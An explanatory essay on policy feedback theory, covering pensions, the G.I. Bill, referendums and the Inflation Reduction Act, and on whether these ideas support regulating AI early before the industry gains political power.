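# Policy feedback theory and the entrenchment of early AI governance choices

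## What does it mean to say that policies create politics?

Policy feedback is the effect of an existing policy on later politics, and through politics on later policy. When a government starts paying a pension, it also creates a group of voters who receive it and a group of officials who know how the scheme works. Legislators who revisit the pension ten years later have to deal with both groups. Political scientists use the theory mainly to explain why some laws and programmes outlast the circumstances that produced them. The theory is relevant to any field where governments are making their first choices, as they now are with artificial intelligence.

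Before the term "policy feedback" existed, the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in a 1935 book on the tariff that "new policies create a new politics". Few of his colleagues took up the idea for decades. Most tried to explain policy as the product of elections, lobbying and party bargains. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, treated policy as a cause of politics as well as a result, and tried to specify how the causation works. By then some historically minded scholars were using the phrase "policies produce politics", but Pierson complained that it covered many different arguments, some of them incompatible.

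The claim that early policies last is easy to confuse with the claim that they last because they create their own defenders. "Entrenchment" here means only that a policy has become hard to remove, which can happen for reasons unrelated to feedback. A constitution may make every law hard to repeal, or nobody may care enough to try.

### Resources, incentives and interpretations

Pierson distinguishes two mechanisms. Policies give people resources and incentives, such as money, legal powers or a reason to organise. Policies also have interpretive effects, in that people draw conclusions from them about government, their own standing or who deserves what. Each mechanism can affect interest groups, officials and the mass public.

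US pensions for Union veterans of the Civil War are the standard example, largely because of Theda Skocpol's *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992), one of the books Pierson was reviewing. According to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Civil War Pensions*, the Arrears Act of 1879 gave disabled veterans a lump sum for the years between leaving the army and applying for a pension. The number of pensioners and spending both rose. The Grand Army of the Republic, the main veterans' organisation, grew from about 45,000 members in 1879 to about 295,000 in 1885, and during that time it set up a committee in Washington to lobby Congress and the Pension Bureau. In 1890 Congress dropped the requirement that a veteran's disability come from his military service.

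Skocpol stresses that veterans organised in earnest after Congress had made the pensions more generous, and that they did so to get more. They had become a constituency, meaning a group that gains from a policy and can organise to defend it. The dates fit this reading but do not prove it, because individual organisers also played a part. George Lemon, a pension attorney, lobbied hard and helped to revive the Grand Army. Pierson's scheme accounts for such people, since a policy can open a niche for political entrepreneurs. Lemon made his living from pension claims, so he had good reason to bring claimants together.

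Sometimes the resource is more direct. Bo Rothstein compared countries' unemployment insurance systems and found that where governments let trade unions run the funds, union membership rose quickly and settled at a higher level. Workers there had a practical reason to join. This is better evidence than the veterans' case because it compares countries with and without the policy.

Policies affect officials by changing state capacity, which is the staff, expertise and legal powers a government can use. The Pension Bureau grew into one of the largest agencies of the federal government and had its own interest in the programme. In the Depression, Swedish officials could build a job-creation policy on the public works programmes they already ran, while British officials, who ran unemployment insurance, found it easier to extend benefits. Pierson nevertheless considered the effect on state capacity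 the least well established part of the theory. A competent civil service has many sources, including war and the timing of democratisation, and he expected individual policies to matter mainly for the specialised skills needed when a new task requires intrusive and complicated supervision.

The veterans' pensions gained defenders, but their interpretive effects discouraged similar programmes. Middle-class reformers saw the pensions as a scandal of party patronage and concluded that the federal government should not be trusted with more programmes of the kind. Their opposition held back federal social spending until the New Deal of the 1930s.

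Pierson was still wary of arguments based on learning. The lessons of a policy are usually open to dispute (he mentions Vietnam and Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty), and people tend to fit new information to what they already believe. A scholar who says that officials "learned" from a past failure has to show that the experience changed what they did and wasn't just a justification they gave afterwards.

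Ordinary voters mostly have less information. Following the political scientist Douglas Arnold, Pierson argues that they respond to a policy only if they notice an outcome and can connect it to a government decision. A manufacturer sees at once what a tariff does for profits, but a shopper who pays more because of it rarely thinks of trade policy. Politicians know this, and prefer policies with early, visible benefits and delayed, indirect costs. Pierson thought that effects on the mass public were the most neglected part of the subject and perhaps the most important. Suzanne Mettler and others later tested for these effects among citizens.

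### Lock-in: two pension reforms

A policy may also survive with hardly anyone fighting for it. This happens through lock-in, when commitments built around the policy make once-possible alternatives impractical. Pierson illustrates this mainly by contrasting Ronald Reagan's and Margaret Thatcher's attempts to reform public pensions.

Since 1939 Social Security, the American public pension, has worked on a pay-as-you-go basis. Today's workers pay the pensions of today's retirees, and will depend in turn on the next generation's contributions. People plan their lives around this arrangement. They save less than they otherwise might, and once they have retired they cannot go back and save more. If a government wanted to replace the scheme with private pensions, which each worker builds up from invested savings, current workers would have to save for their own old age while still paying for the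 people already retired. This is known as the "double-payment problem". If, to take invented figures, supporting the retired costs workers ten per cent of their wages and a private pension requires another ten, those workers give up twenty. The cost of switching grows as the scheme matures, because more people hold claims on it.

Pierson attributes Reagan's failure to restructure a mature scheme partly to this double payment. Thatcher faced a far smaller one. Conservative and Labour governments had alternated through the 1960s and 1970s, and Britain had never developed a mature public pension linked to earnings. Her government achieved a large shift towards private provision.

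Pensions are only part of the explanation, because Britain and the United States also differed in their political institutions. A British prime minister with a parliamentary majority can pass laws that an American president would have to persuade Congress to accept, and a comparison of two cases cannot separate the effects of pensions from those of institutions. Pierson holds that feedback rarely operates apart from the surrounding institutions. The comparison still establishes a mechanism that needs no lobby. Pierson observes that lock-in tends to take an issue out of politics, since nobody campaigns for an alternative that has become unthinkable. American housing and transport policy after 1945 worked in a similar way. Families and firms invested in suburbs and roads, and those investments later narrowed the government's choices even on energy and school desegregation.

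### Why early steps count for more

The pension case suggests that the timing of government action matters. Pierson (2000) turned this into a general argument in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*. He restricts "path dependence" to processes with increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes the next step along it more likely because switching to another path keeps getting harder. Many writers use the term more loosely, to mean little more than that history matters.

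He illustrates the idea with the Polya urn, a standard device in probability theory. A very large urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. After a second red, it is 3/4. Nobody can predict the final mixture at the outset, but the mixture stabilises as the urn fills, and the early draws influence it most.

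It is possible to work out how much more they count. Suppose that the urn holds *n* balls, of which *r* are red. With probability *r*/*n* the next draw is red, and the red share becomes (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Otherwise it becomes *r*/(*n* + 1). The expected share after the draw is therefore

(*r*/*n*) × (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1) + (1 − *r*/*n*) × *r*/(*n* + 1) = *r*/*n*,

which is the share before the draw. The same holds for every later draw, so the expected final share of red always equals its present share. For an urn with one ball of each colour that is 1/2. Add one extra red ball at the start and it rises to 2/3. Add the same ball when the urn already holds 50 of each and it rises only to 51/101, or about 50.5 per cent. The early ball gives red a 75 per cent chance of ending in the majority, and the late ball gives it a 54 per cent chance.

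The urn is an incomplete model of politics because nothing is ever removed from it, whereas legislatures repeal laws, cut budgets and close agencies. Removing 40 red balls from an urn that held 50 of each colour would lower the expected share of red from 1/2 to 1/6, so a late event would matter a great deal. The urn can also settle at any mixture, while Pierson suspects that many social processes have only a couple of possible resting points. He expects "bounded change" in politics rather than a permanent freeze, with people choosing from a narrowed set of options until something wears away or overwhelms the forces that kept the old path going.

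The urn shows what follows if commitments accumulate. To explain why they might accumulate in politics, Pierson borrows from economics. W. Brian Arthur identified four conditions under which a technology gains from being ahead: it is expensive to set up, people get better at using it with practice, it is worth more to each user when others use it too, and buyers try to pick the likely winner, which helps it to win. Douglass North argued that institutions often meet the same conditions. Pierson adds four features that make politics especially prone to increasing returns.

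- **Collective action.** Most of what people want from politics, such as a law or clean air, goes to everyone whether or not they helped to get it. Organising is therefore costly to begin, and people join efforts that they expect others to join, so that a group which has got over the initial hurdle has a lasting advantage over one which has not.
- **Dense institutions.** Laws bind people who dislike them. A worker with a bad employer can look for another, but a citizen cannot easily leave a tax code, and so people acquire the skills and contacts that suit the rules they live under. Each such adjustment raises the cost of changing the rules.
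- **The use of authority to enlarge power.** Those who hold office can rewrite the rules in their own favour. A small advantage can widen in this way until the weaker side gives up and open conflict stops.
- **Complexity.** Politics has no equivalent of price or profit to show that something is failing. Years may separate a decision from its results, and people filter out information that contradicts their view of how things work, so mistakes can go uncorrected for a long time.

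For the first of these, Pierson cites figures from Skocpol, who traced every voluntary association that had ever enrolled more than one per cent of the American population (half that for groups confined to one sex). She found 58 from the 1830s onwards, of which 26 were still above the threshold in the late 1990s. Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above it. That is impressive for organisations that lived through industrialisation and two world wars. It is weaker evidence of increasing returns, since more than half of the 58 had fallen below the threshold, and a group may survive simply because people still want what it offers.

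### Is harmful lock-in rare?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that the past constrains the present, but doubt that it often does so in a way anyone should worry about. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) illustrates this with the contest between two home video formats, VHS and Beta, which VHS won. If the formats were equally good, an accident may have settled the matter, but nobody lost by it. If Beta turned out to be better only later, the choice is regrettable, but buyers did as well as they could with what they knew. The outcome contradicts standard economics only if people could have reached a better one, had the information to recognise it, and still failed to do so. Liebowitz and Margolis call this "third-degree" path dependence and argue that it is rare in markets, because avoidable losses are also opportunities for profit.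 Whoever owns the better product can invest in it early, with patents and capital markets to make the wait worthwhile. They also dispute their opponents' favourite example, the supposedly inferior QWERTY keyboard, which Pierson had called classic in 1993.

Under their strict test, an arrangement counts as a failure only if the gain from switching exceeds the full cost, including the cost of getting everyone to agree. The double-payment problem makes leaving Social Security expensive. That is enough for lock-in in Pierson's sense, but it does not show that Americans would be better off with something else.

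Pierson replies that a test of this kind may suit a policymaker deciding what to fix, but a historian explaining why a country took one course and not another needs to understand lock-in whether or not anyone could have avoided it. Even in economics, many benefits of an early lead go to a whole region or industry, and no single investor can capture them. His main reply is that the correcting forces are much weaker in politics. Nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital against the long-run returns from a better civil service, and badly run agencies seldom lose their customers to a rival. Politicians also have short horizons. When an adviser urged David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, to deal with Social Security's long-term finances, he declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem". The burdens of a switch come immediately, while the benefits arrive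 under a later government. Lawmakers also often make their work hard to undo on purpose, to protect it from opponents who may win the next election.

He does concede that governments have one advantage over markets, which is that they can order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did with the metric system. This might never happen in a market. He thinks such coordinated changes are likely only where switching is fairly easy.

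The reply is persuasive about the weakness of the correcting forces, but it leaves open how often harmful lock-in occurs. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) leave that open too. In their encyclopaedia entry *Path Dependence*, they say that claims of inferior lock-in lack empirical support in private markets, but that "[i]n nonmarket contexts less is known."

### New fields and organised opponents

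If early steps count for more, feedback should be strongest where few organisations yet exist. Pierson argued this in 1993 about issues, and whole countries such as those of post-communist Eastern Europe, where interest groups were not well established. Starting an organisation is expensive, and people prefer to put their time and money into one that has already proved itself, so a small initial advantage can last. His evidence is the American women's movement of the early 1960s. The federal government did little more than set up a network of state commissions, which subsidised communication among activists, but because there were few rival organisations, this modest help affected the shape the movement took. One episode cannot establish a general rule, and Pierson offered the idea as a hypothesis, but it is clearly relevant to fields such as artificial intelligence, where many interest groups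 are young.

An early policy may also give its opponents a reason to organise. Pierson's example of this countermobilisation comes from David Vogel's history of American business lobbying. Earlier regulation had often dealt with one industry at a time, but many of the statutes Congress passed in the first half of the 1970s applied to companies in many industries. Executives who had had little in common politically discovered a shared interest. They founded the Business Roundtable and revived older bodies such as the Chamber of Commerce.

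Countermobilisation is one source of self-undermining feedback, which weakens a policy by creating losers, visible costs or organised opponents. Self-reinforcing feedback instead strengthens support for a policy or makes it harder to abandon. Early work on the theory dealt mostly with reinforcement, and some readers came to see it as the normal outcome. Galvin and Thurston (2017), in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, object that it is only one possibility, since some policies never take hold and others break down over time. Vogel's case shows that regulation changed how business organised, but it does not settle which outcome to expect, because opponents can organise against a policy without ending it.

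## How often do policies entrench themselves, and why do some fail to?

The best-known evidence for policy feedback comes from the G.I. Bill and Social Security, two American programmes that gave large, visible benefits to millions of people.

### Veterans and pensioners

The G.I. Bill of 1944 paid for veterans of the Second World War to attend college or learn a trade, and about 51 per cent of them, or 7.8 million people, used these benefits. In *Bringing the State Back In to Civic Engagement*, Mettler (2002) examined whether the benefits also made them more active citizens. She surveyed surviving veterans by post in 1998 and compared users with non-users. Her *How the G.I. Bill Built the Middle Class and Enhanced Democracy* says that users reported involvement in 50 per cent more civic associations and were significantly more active in politics. She also interviewed 28 veterans. *Soldiers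 to Citizens*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that she found users more likely to vote and to run for office.

Mettler attributes the difference to both of Pierson's mechanisms. Education gave veterans skills useful in public life, and generous treatment left many feeling that they owed something in return. One veteran, Luke LaPorta, would never have gone to college without the benefits, which he called "a hell of a gift". He later set up Little League baseball teams all over central New York.

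Veterans decided for themselves whether to enrol, which makes the effect of the benefits hard to isolate. Ambitious or sociable men may have been more likely both to go to college and to join clubs, and the survey cannot fully separate the influence of character from that of the benefits. Nearly two-thirds of the war's veterans had also died by 1998, and the survivors were recalling events from decades earlier. *No Soldier Left Behind*, in the Claremont Review of Books, objects that Mettler never compares veterans with non-veterans, although civic participation rose among veterans generally. *Military Service, Combat Experience, and Civic Participation* (Wilson and Ruger, 2020) found in a large national survey that veterans took part in groups more than other men did, and combat veterans most of all. Everyone in Mettler's comparison had served, so military service alone cannot explain her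 result, but combat could explain some of it if users of the benefits had seen more fighting than non-users.

To avoid self-selection, economists studying the bill's effects on schooling and income compare men born just early enough for the wartime draft with men born just too late, since a few months' difference in age has little to do with ambition. But the older men both served in the military and received the benefits, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Mettler's civic finding is best read as a strong association with a plausible explanation. It also concerns citizens more than the policy itself, because a veteran can be active in civic life without defending the G.I. Bill.

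Social Security allows a better test in one respect. Nearly all older Americans receive it, so few people select themselves into the programme. *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell 2002) starts from the fact that richer Americans usually take more part in politics than poorer ones. But among the elderly, the poor have more at stake in Social Security. In 1992 it supplied more than 80 per cent of the income of the poorest two-fifths and only 18 per cent of the income of the richest fifth. If having a stake in the programme leads people to take part in politics, poorer seniors should take more part than richer ones when Social Security is the issue.

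In a 1990 survey that asked 235 recipients aged 65 or over about Social Security, Campbell found that those with higher incomes were less likely to have contacted an official to complain about their payments. Voting and donating with the programme in mind rose with income at first and then fell. General enthusiasm for politics would have produced the opposite pattern, so the result is hard to dismiss. However, the sample was small and complaints were rare, with an estimated probability of 6 per cent or less at every income level. Some complaints may also have concerned a personal problem with a payment rather than the future of the programme.

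Campbell, in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, links older Americans' political activity to the survival of Social Security. They were once the least politically active age group. As Social Security grew, it gave them a steady income, time to take part and a shared interest that parties and lobby groups could appeal to, and by the early 1980s they were more active than younger people. In 1981 the Reagan administration tried to cut benefits for early retirees and delay cost-of-living increases. Letters poured into Congress, and the proposals soon disappeared. This is the full sequence the theory describes, in which a policy creates a constituency that then defends it. However, there was no similar group of older Americans without Social Security to compare them with, and their health and medical insurance improved over the same decades, which could also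 have raised their activity. Lynch and Myrskyla (2009), in *Always the third rail*, found that pensioners' support for existing pension systems differed markedly between countries, which counts against the idea that recipients always defend their benefits out of self-interest.

Evidence that policies change what people think is weaker still. Campbell (2012), in *Policy Makes Mass Politics*, reviews two decades of research and describes several null results. In one study, she and Kimberly Morgan examined a 2003 law that gave private insurers a larger role in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for the elderly. They compared people who joined the new private plans with people who did not, before and after the change. This handles self-selection better than the G.I. Bill survey because it accounts for differences that existed before anyone enrolled. They found no change in views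 about government's role in health insurance. Joe Soss and Sanford Schram found that Americans thought no better of welfare after the 1996 reform, although it introduced work requirements and time limits that most of the public wanted.

Some programmes have even discouraged their recipients from taking part in politics, and so failed to turn them into a constituency. Families on the main American welfare programme dealt with caseworkers whose decisions could seem arbitrary, and Soss found that the families came to distrust government in general. They took part in politics less than their low incomes alone would predict.

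### Benefits that people do not notice

Campbell suggests that many people may not have known what the Medicare and welfare reforms changed. Mettler developed a broader version of this point in her 2011 book *The Submerged State*, which examines the large part of American social policy that reaches people through the tax code or private firms. A homeowner who deducts mortgage interest pays less tax but never receives a government cheque, and an employee with tax-subsidised health insurance deals with an employer and an insurer. Both benefit from public policy but have little reason to notice it.

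In a 2008 survey, Mettler asked people whether they had ever used a government social programme and then asked about specific benefits. About 60 per cent of those who had claimed the mortgage interest deduction and about 44 per cent of Social Security recipients had answered no to the first question. The difference fits her argument, but the second figure suggests that a monthly payment is not always enough to make people think of the government.

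A submerged benefit may win few defenders among the public and still be very hard to remove, because the firms that deliver it know that they earn money from it. Jacob Hacker's history of American health insurance, which Campbell summarises, gives an example. Employers began offering insurance widely during the Second World War, the tax code later subsidised it, and the arrangement created interests that blocked reform for many years. Traceability matters most where a policy depends on ordinary voters to defend it.

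### Narrow wins and narrow losses

Scholars chose most of these programmes because they were large or had already lasted, so we cannot tell from them how often policies in general persist. The Stanford economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied the question more systematically by following more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900 (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023).

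Popular policies are more likely both to pass and to last, so simply comparing policies that passed with those that failed would exaggerate the effect of passing. Freitas-Groff therefore used a regression discontinuity design, including only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, which was usually 50 per cent. A measure that won 50.5 per cent of the vote had almost the same support as one that won 49.5 per cent, and bad weather might have changed either result. On average, the two groups should differ in little except that one became law, so if they differ decades later, the vote is the likely cause.

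After 100 years, just under 80 per cent of the proposals that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed. Most of the failed proposals that became law did so in the first years or decades after the vote. So out of every 100 proposals that narrowly passed, about 80 were law a century later, but some 40 of those would probably have been law by then even if they had lost the vote, which leaves 40 that the vote accounts for. Smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums showed a similar pattern, although in Congress failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form.

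Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence mainly to fading attention. Public interest in a question is unusually high when it reaches the ballot, then falls back to a more ordinary level, and few people try to repeal a law that passed or revive a proposal that lost. The persistence does not seem to be explained by the policies being trivial, since neither a rating of each policy's importance nor official forecasts of its effect on the budget predicted how long the effect of the vote would last. Policies that directly affected more people, or had received more news coverage beforehand, persisted somewhat less. This fits poorly with feedback theory, which suggests that a policy with more beneficiaries will have more defenders, though it may also have more opponents.

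Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies changed people's minds or built their own support over time. Proposals that failed also support this conclusion. About 60 per cent of them were still not law a century later, and a policy that never took effect cannot have created a constituency. Inattention explains why both passed and failed proposals tended to keep their status, while feedback from the new policy could explain this only for those that passed.

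A policy's persistence therefore does not prove that feedback occurred. But the result is an average, so feedback could still be strong in a minority of cases, such as Social Security. Freitas-Groff's design also measures only whether a given policy survives, so it would miss effects on the politics of neighbouring issues.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, a climate law whose designers were counting on policy feedback. It offered tax credits, grants and loans for clean energy, worth up to $730 billion over ten years by one official projection. One credit paid companies to make batteries, solar panels and wind turbines in the United States. The designers planned for the new factories to give workers, suppliers and local politicians a reason to defend the law, whichever party they supported. The Act also avoided imposing visible costs,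 to give opponents less to organise against.

Much of the clean-energy investment that followed the Inflation Reduction Act was in Republican districts, so a Republican Congress might have been expected to protect it. Mihan and Fankhauser (2025), in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act’s clean energy*, counted $421 billion of private clean-energy investment that companies announced between August 2022 and September 2024, of which about $327 billion, or 78 per cent, was in districts with Republican representatives. *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the Republican share of the Act's expected investment at 85 per cent and of its jobs at 68 per cent.

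There were early signs that the plan might work. Eighteen House Republicans wrote to the Speaker in August 2024 asking him to keep the credits, and fourteen of them were still in the House in January 2025. Mihan and Fankhauser identified another eighteen who might join them. They predicted that large-scale repeal would be difficult because the Republican majority was three seats at most. But they warned that party leaders might get even the signatories to vote with the party.

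The warning proved more accurate than the prediction. None of the fourteen voted against the House's 2025 budget bill, which repealed the credits. The final law made deep cuts to the Act's grant and loan programmes and set earlier end dates for many of its tax credits. Wind and solar power were among the main losers, while support for nuclear power continued.

In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd studied why the law's expected defenders failed to appear. They compared presidential voting in counties that received new clean-energy factories under Joe Biden with voting in similar counties that did not. If voters had noticed the investment and credited the government, Kamala Harris should have done better in 2024 in the counties with new factories. Across three statistical models and three ways of choosing the counties,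 every estimated effect was close to zero and statistically indistinguishable from it. The factories may have had an effect too small to detect, but the law's designers had hoped for a larger one.

Bergquist and Shepherd then interviewed people around two Ford battery plants, in Calhoun County, Michigan, and Hardin County, Kentucky. The companies expected to create 1,700 jobs in Michigan and 5,000 in Kentucky, or one for every 22 residents there. Almost everyone they interviewed welcomed the jobs, but few thought the projects depended on federal incentives. Local leaders mostly credited the state governments, which had paid for land and infrastructure. They also assumed that the companies had spent too much to abandon the projects. (In December 2025 Ford announced that it would move both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.) Leaders of the construction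 and electrical unions did see the connection to federal policy clearly, but one of them had trouble convincing his own members that the Trump administration would undo policies that benefited them.

Politicians did little to tell voters about the connection. Only one federal legislator, Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan, publicly linked either plant to the Act, in a single tweet. Republican legislators from the two areas criticised federal support for electric vehicles. The residents had a point, however, since the companies had announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, before the Act existed. The Act's tax credits strengthened projects that were already under way, so these plants are an imperfect test of whether people recognise what a federal policy has done for them.

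Opponents of the Michigan plant had an easier task than its supporters, because people who disliked its appearance or feared its environmental effects already lived in the area and could vote, whereas most of its future workers had not yet arrived. In Marshall Township, near the plant, three candidates campaigned against local officials who had supported the project, and all three won by wide margins in the August 2024 primary. No similar campaign emerged in Kentucky. The state had bought the site more than two decades earlier, and the surrounding community had no elected officials for opponents to remove.

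Local industry can sway a vote in Congress under other conditions. Nathan Mariano's CSIS analysis examines a 2023 House vote on allowing new tariffs on imported solar panels. Most members followed their party, but twelve Democrats broke with President Biden to support the tariffs. Each solar factory in a Democrat's district more than doubled the likelihood of such a vote. The vote covered only the tariffs, which divided the solar industry, so a defector could help local manufacturers without taking sides for or against clean energy. By contrast, a Republican who wanted to save the tax credits in 2025 would have had to hold up the party's entire budget.

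Commentators disagree about whether the strategy or its execution was at fault. In *After the Green Vortex*, Ted Nordhaus, a founder of the energy and environment think tank the Breakthrough Institute, argues that the strategy was wrong from the start and that Democrats used the promise of local benefits as an excuse not to negotiate with Republicans. He points out that programmes from the infrastructure and semiconductor laws, which had passed with Republican votes, largely survived the 2025 cuts. This comparison is only suggestive, because those laws may have been less divisive to begin with, which would explain both the Republican votes and the programmes' survival.

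Matthew Yglesias partly defends the Act in Slow Boring's *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it*. He stresses that it provoked very little national backlash, unlike Barack Obama's health reform, and that some important provisions survived. He blames the damage on the Biden administration's other choices. It angered voters by restricting fossil fuels and regulating household appliances, and it never fully committed to reforms that would have made clean energy easier to build. He argues that if Harris had won, the investments would have had four more years to produce results.

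Bergquist and Shepherd give reason to doubt that more time before the 2024 election would have helped at the two sites they studied. The Act did not determine when those projects began, so passing it a year earlier would not have brought the workers there sooner. Yglesias's argument about a further four years is harder to test. By then, factories would have opened and their workforces settled, but voters might still have credited the state or the company.

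### What makes a policy durable?

In a 2015 article, *When Policies Undo Themselves*, the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver describe how policies can weaken their own support. A policy may impose unforeseen losses on groups that are already organised. Voters also tend to feel losses more sharply than gains of the same size, which gives ambitious politicians an opening to attack the policy. New alternatives may also become available over time. The first mechanism, unforeseen losses to organised groups, fits Marshall Township well. The Act as a whole is harder to explain this way, because Congress cut it back although few voters blamed it for anything. Even a policy that does not weaken its own support is vulnerable if hardly anyone will fight for it.

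Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) helps to explain the gap by contrasting the deregulation of American airlines in 1978 with the tax reform of 1986. Airlines rebuilt their businesses around deregulation, which made going back impractical. The tax reform closed many loopholes without changing who had an interest in reopening them, and Congress gradually added new ones. On this account, a policy that benefits people does not become entrenched unless they also reorganise their affairs or their politics around it. The battery plants had begun to have that effect on the building unions, whose membership grew, but not on the much larger workforce that had yet to be hired.

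Visible benefits are the best-tested condition for durability, but researchers have mostly measured their effect on political participation and much less often on whether a policy survives. The evidence that organised recipients help a policy last comes from histories, such as Social Security's, and a few votes, such as the one on solar tariffs. Having time to mature plausibly helps too, since Social Security paid modest pensions to a fraction of retirees in its early years and reached nearly all older Americans only by the 1970s, whereas Congress cut back the Inflation Reduction Act within three years. But old policies may also be safer because people have stopped paying attention to them, and few studies can separate the two explanations.

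Cross-party support is the least tested of the four, and it is not essential. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, Obama's health reform, passed with no Republican votes. By 2017, millions of people had insurance through it, and a Republican Congress tried and failed to repeal it.

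## Does the theory favour regulating AI early?

An industry that grows without regulation can gather defenders over time, just as a policy can. When a government decides to act, the firms may have the money and political allies to stop it. But acting early means writing rules before anyone knows what they should contain. Scholars of technology call this trade-off the Collingridge dilemma. Shen applies it to AI in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, arguing that the technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is young and hard to control once society depends on it.

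### A race between regulators and an industry

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, turns the dilemma into an argument about political power. If policymakers knew the best rule for AI, they could impose it before the industry became strong, but they do not yet know it. Laboratory tests reveal little about how a technology affects society, so policymakers have to learn mostly from its use, and the amount of use depends on how fast the industry grows. That growth also gives the industry political power, so regulators are in a race to learn what to do before firms can block them.

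Economic size does not convert directly into political power. Callander relies on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that organised groups with a large stake in an issue usually defeat a public that cares only a little. Politicians want votes, so a group's power depends on how many it can deliver. That depends on numbers (the voters who work in the industry and its supply chain), message (how much the public sympathises with the group), money, and coverage (where its voters live under the electoral rules in force). As a warning, Callander cites cryptocurrency firms, which used their enormous market valuations to become the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

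AI firms may not be equally strong on all four, since an industry with plenty of money can still have a poor message. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 per cent described themselves as worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 per cent as optimistic or excited.

Callander also expects politics to narrow the range of technical approaches. The first firms in the market are also the first to become politically active, and if a newcomer with a different approach threatens to overtake them, they can lobby for standards that suit their own. Newcomers who foresee this have a reason to copy the leaders' approach, which leaves the alternatives unexplored. Lock-in from practice at least means that people have become good at using the technology they are stuck with, a benefit that lock-in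 from lobbying lacks.

The argument resembles policy feedback, but Callander never uses the term. In Pierson's cases a policy creates the constituency, whereas in Callander's argument the market creates it and the lack of a policy lets it grow. Both accounts predict that late action will be harder than early action, but evidence for one does not support the other, and we cannot infer from the history of Social Security how quickly AI firms gain influence. *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (2026), which describes a benchmark for policy simulation, does cite policy feedback theory by name, but only as background, not as a reason to regulate AI early.

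Callander recommends measures that keep the government able to act later, rather than detailed rules written in ignorance. One is to create an agency for AI in advance or give an existing agency clear authority over it. Otherwise, because several American agencies have overlapping powers, firms and activists can seek out the friendliest. Once an agency has authority, its opponents need new legislation to take it away, and the Senate's filibuster makes that difficult. He suggests that the finance industry might look different today if Congress had created its consumer protection bureau before the abuses of the 2000s rather than after them.

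In feedback theory's terms, creating an AI agency early builds state capacity and gives regulation a defender inside government, as the Pension Bureau was for veterans' pensions. Callander accepts that the industry may capture the agency. The filibuster would protect an AI agency once it existed, but it also makes one hard to create.

Callander's other remedy is to stop market power from turning into political power. A government could separate the richest parts of the industry from the parts that employ many people and enjoy public sympathy, so that no single firm has wealth, a large workforce and public sympathy all at once. Firms in a divided industry would lobby against each other, and so reveal information about the technology that a united industry would withhold. Callander only sketches this remedy and does not estimate how fast the industry's power grows. Firms would presumably fight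 a separation as hard as any other rule.

An industry's political power may not grow steadily either, because visible harm creates opposition, and a scandal can make it possible to pass a rule that lobbyists had blocked for years. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, observe that high-profile incidents have driven shifts in AI policy, including a backlash against an algorithm Britain used to process visas.

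### Policy windows and the internet

Stix and Maas nevertheless warned of a "closing window of opportunity", expecting AI policy to become more rigid as public perceptions and the interests of those involved settled. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which combines a survey of legislators with case studies, offers some evidence that the window was open at first. Early support for AI policy was broad and bipartisan, even for some types of regulation that might have been expected to divide the parties. The researchers attribute this to the newness of the issue, because the parties had no established positions and coalitions had not yet formed. The finding fits Pierson's hypothesis about fields with young interest groups, though it concerns how easily legislators agree rather than how long their laws last.

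Bommasani, Singer and colleagues use history to make the case for regulating early. They argue that early design choices create "enduring path dependencies", with the internet as their main example, but take no position on particular legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom requested their study in September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models.

The US Department of Defense built the early internet for a small community whose members trusted one another. An early warning about security came in 1976, when an article in a computing journal documented 339 computer-related crimes with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris, who became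 the first person convicted under the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but did not make structural changes to the network's security. Commercial providers and millions of users then built on the existing design. By 2002, according to Bommasani and colleagues, its security flaws were effectively locked in.

This is a good example of lock-in but a weaker one of policy feedback, since no constituency had to campaign for an insecure internet. The cost of that insecurity is also uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues put the damage at "millions of dollars annually" but, in the next sentence, put consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which in the United States would be hundreds of billions of dollars or more. They acknowledge that later correction is easier for AI than for the internet, because developers can test a model in isolation and have more control over its release.

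Adam Thierer draws a very different lesson from the same history in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025). Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, credits the internet's success to the restraint of Congress and the Clinton administration in the 1990s. By 2022 the digital economy accounted for about 10 per cent of American GDP. The two readings are compatible, because Bommasani and colleagues are concerned with the security of the network's design and Thierer with the regulation of businesses that used it. A government could have demanded better security in the 1980s and still have left online shops alone in the 1990s. Neither account shows what would have happened under different policies, and stricter security might have slowed the network's spread.

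### Mistakes and moats

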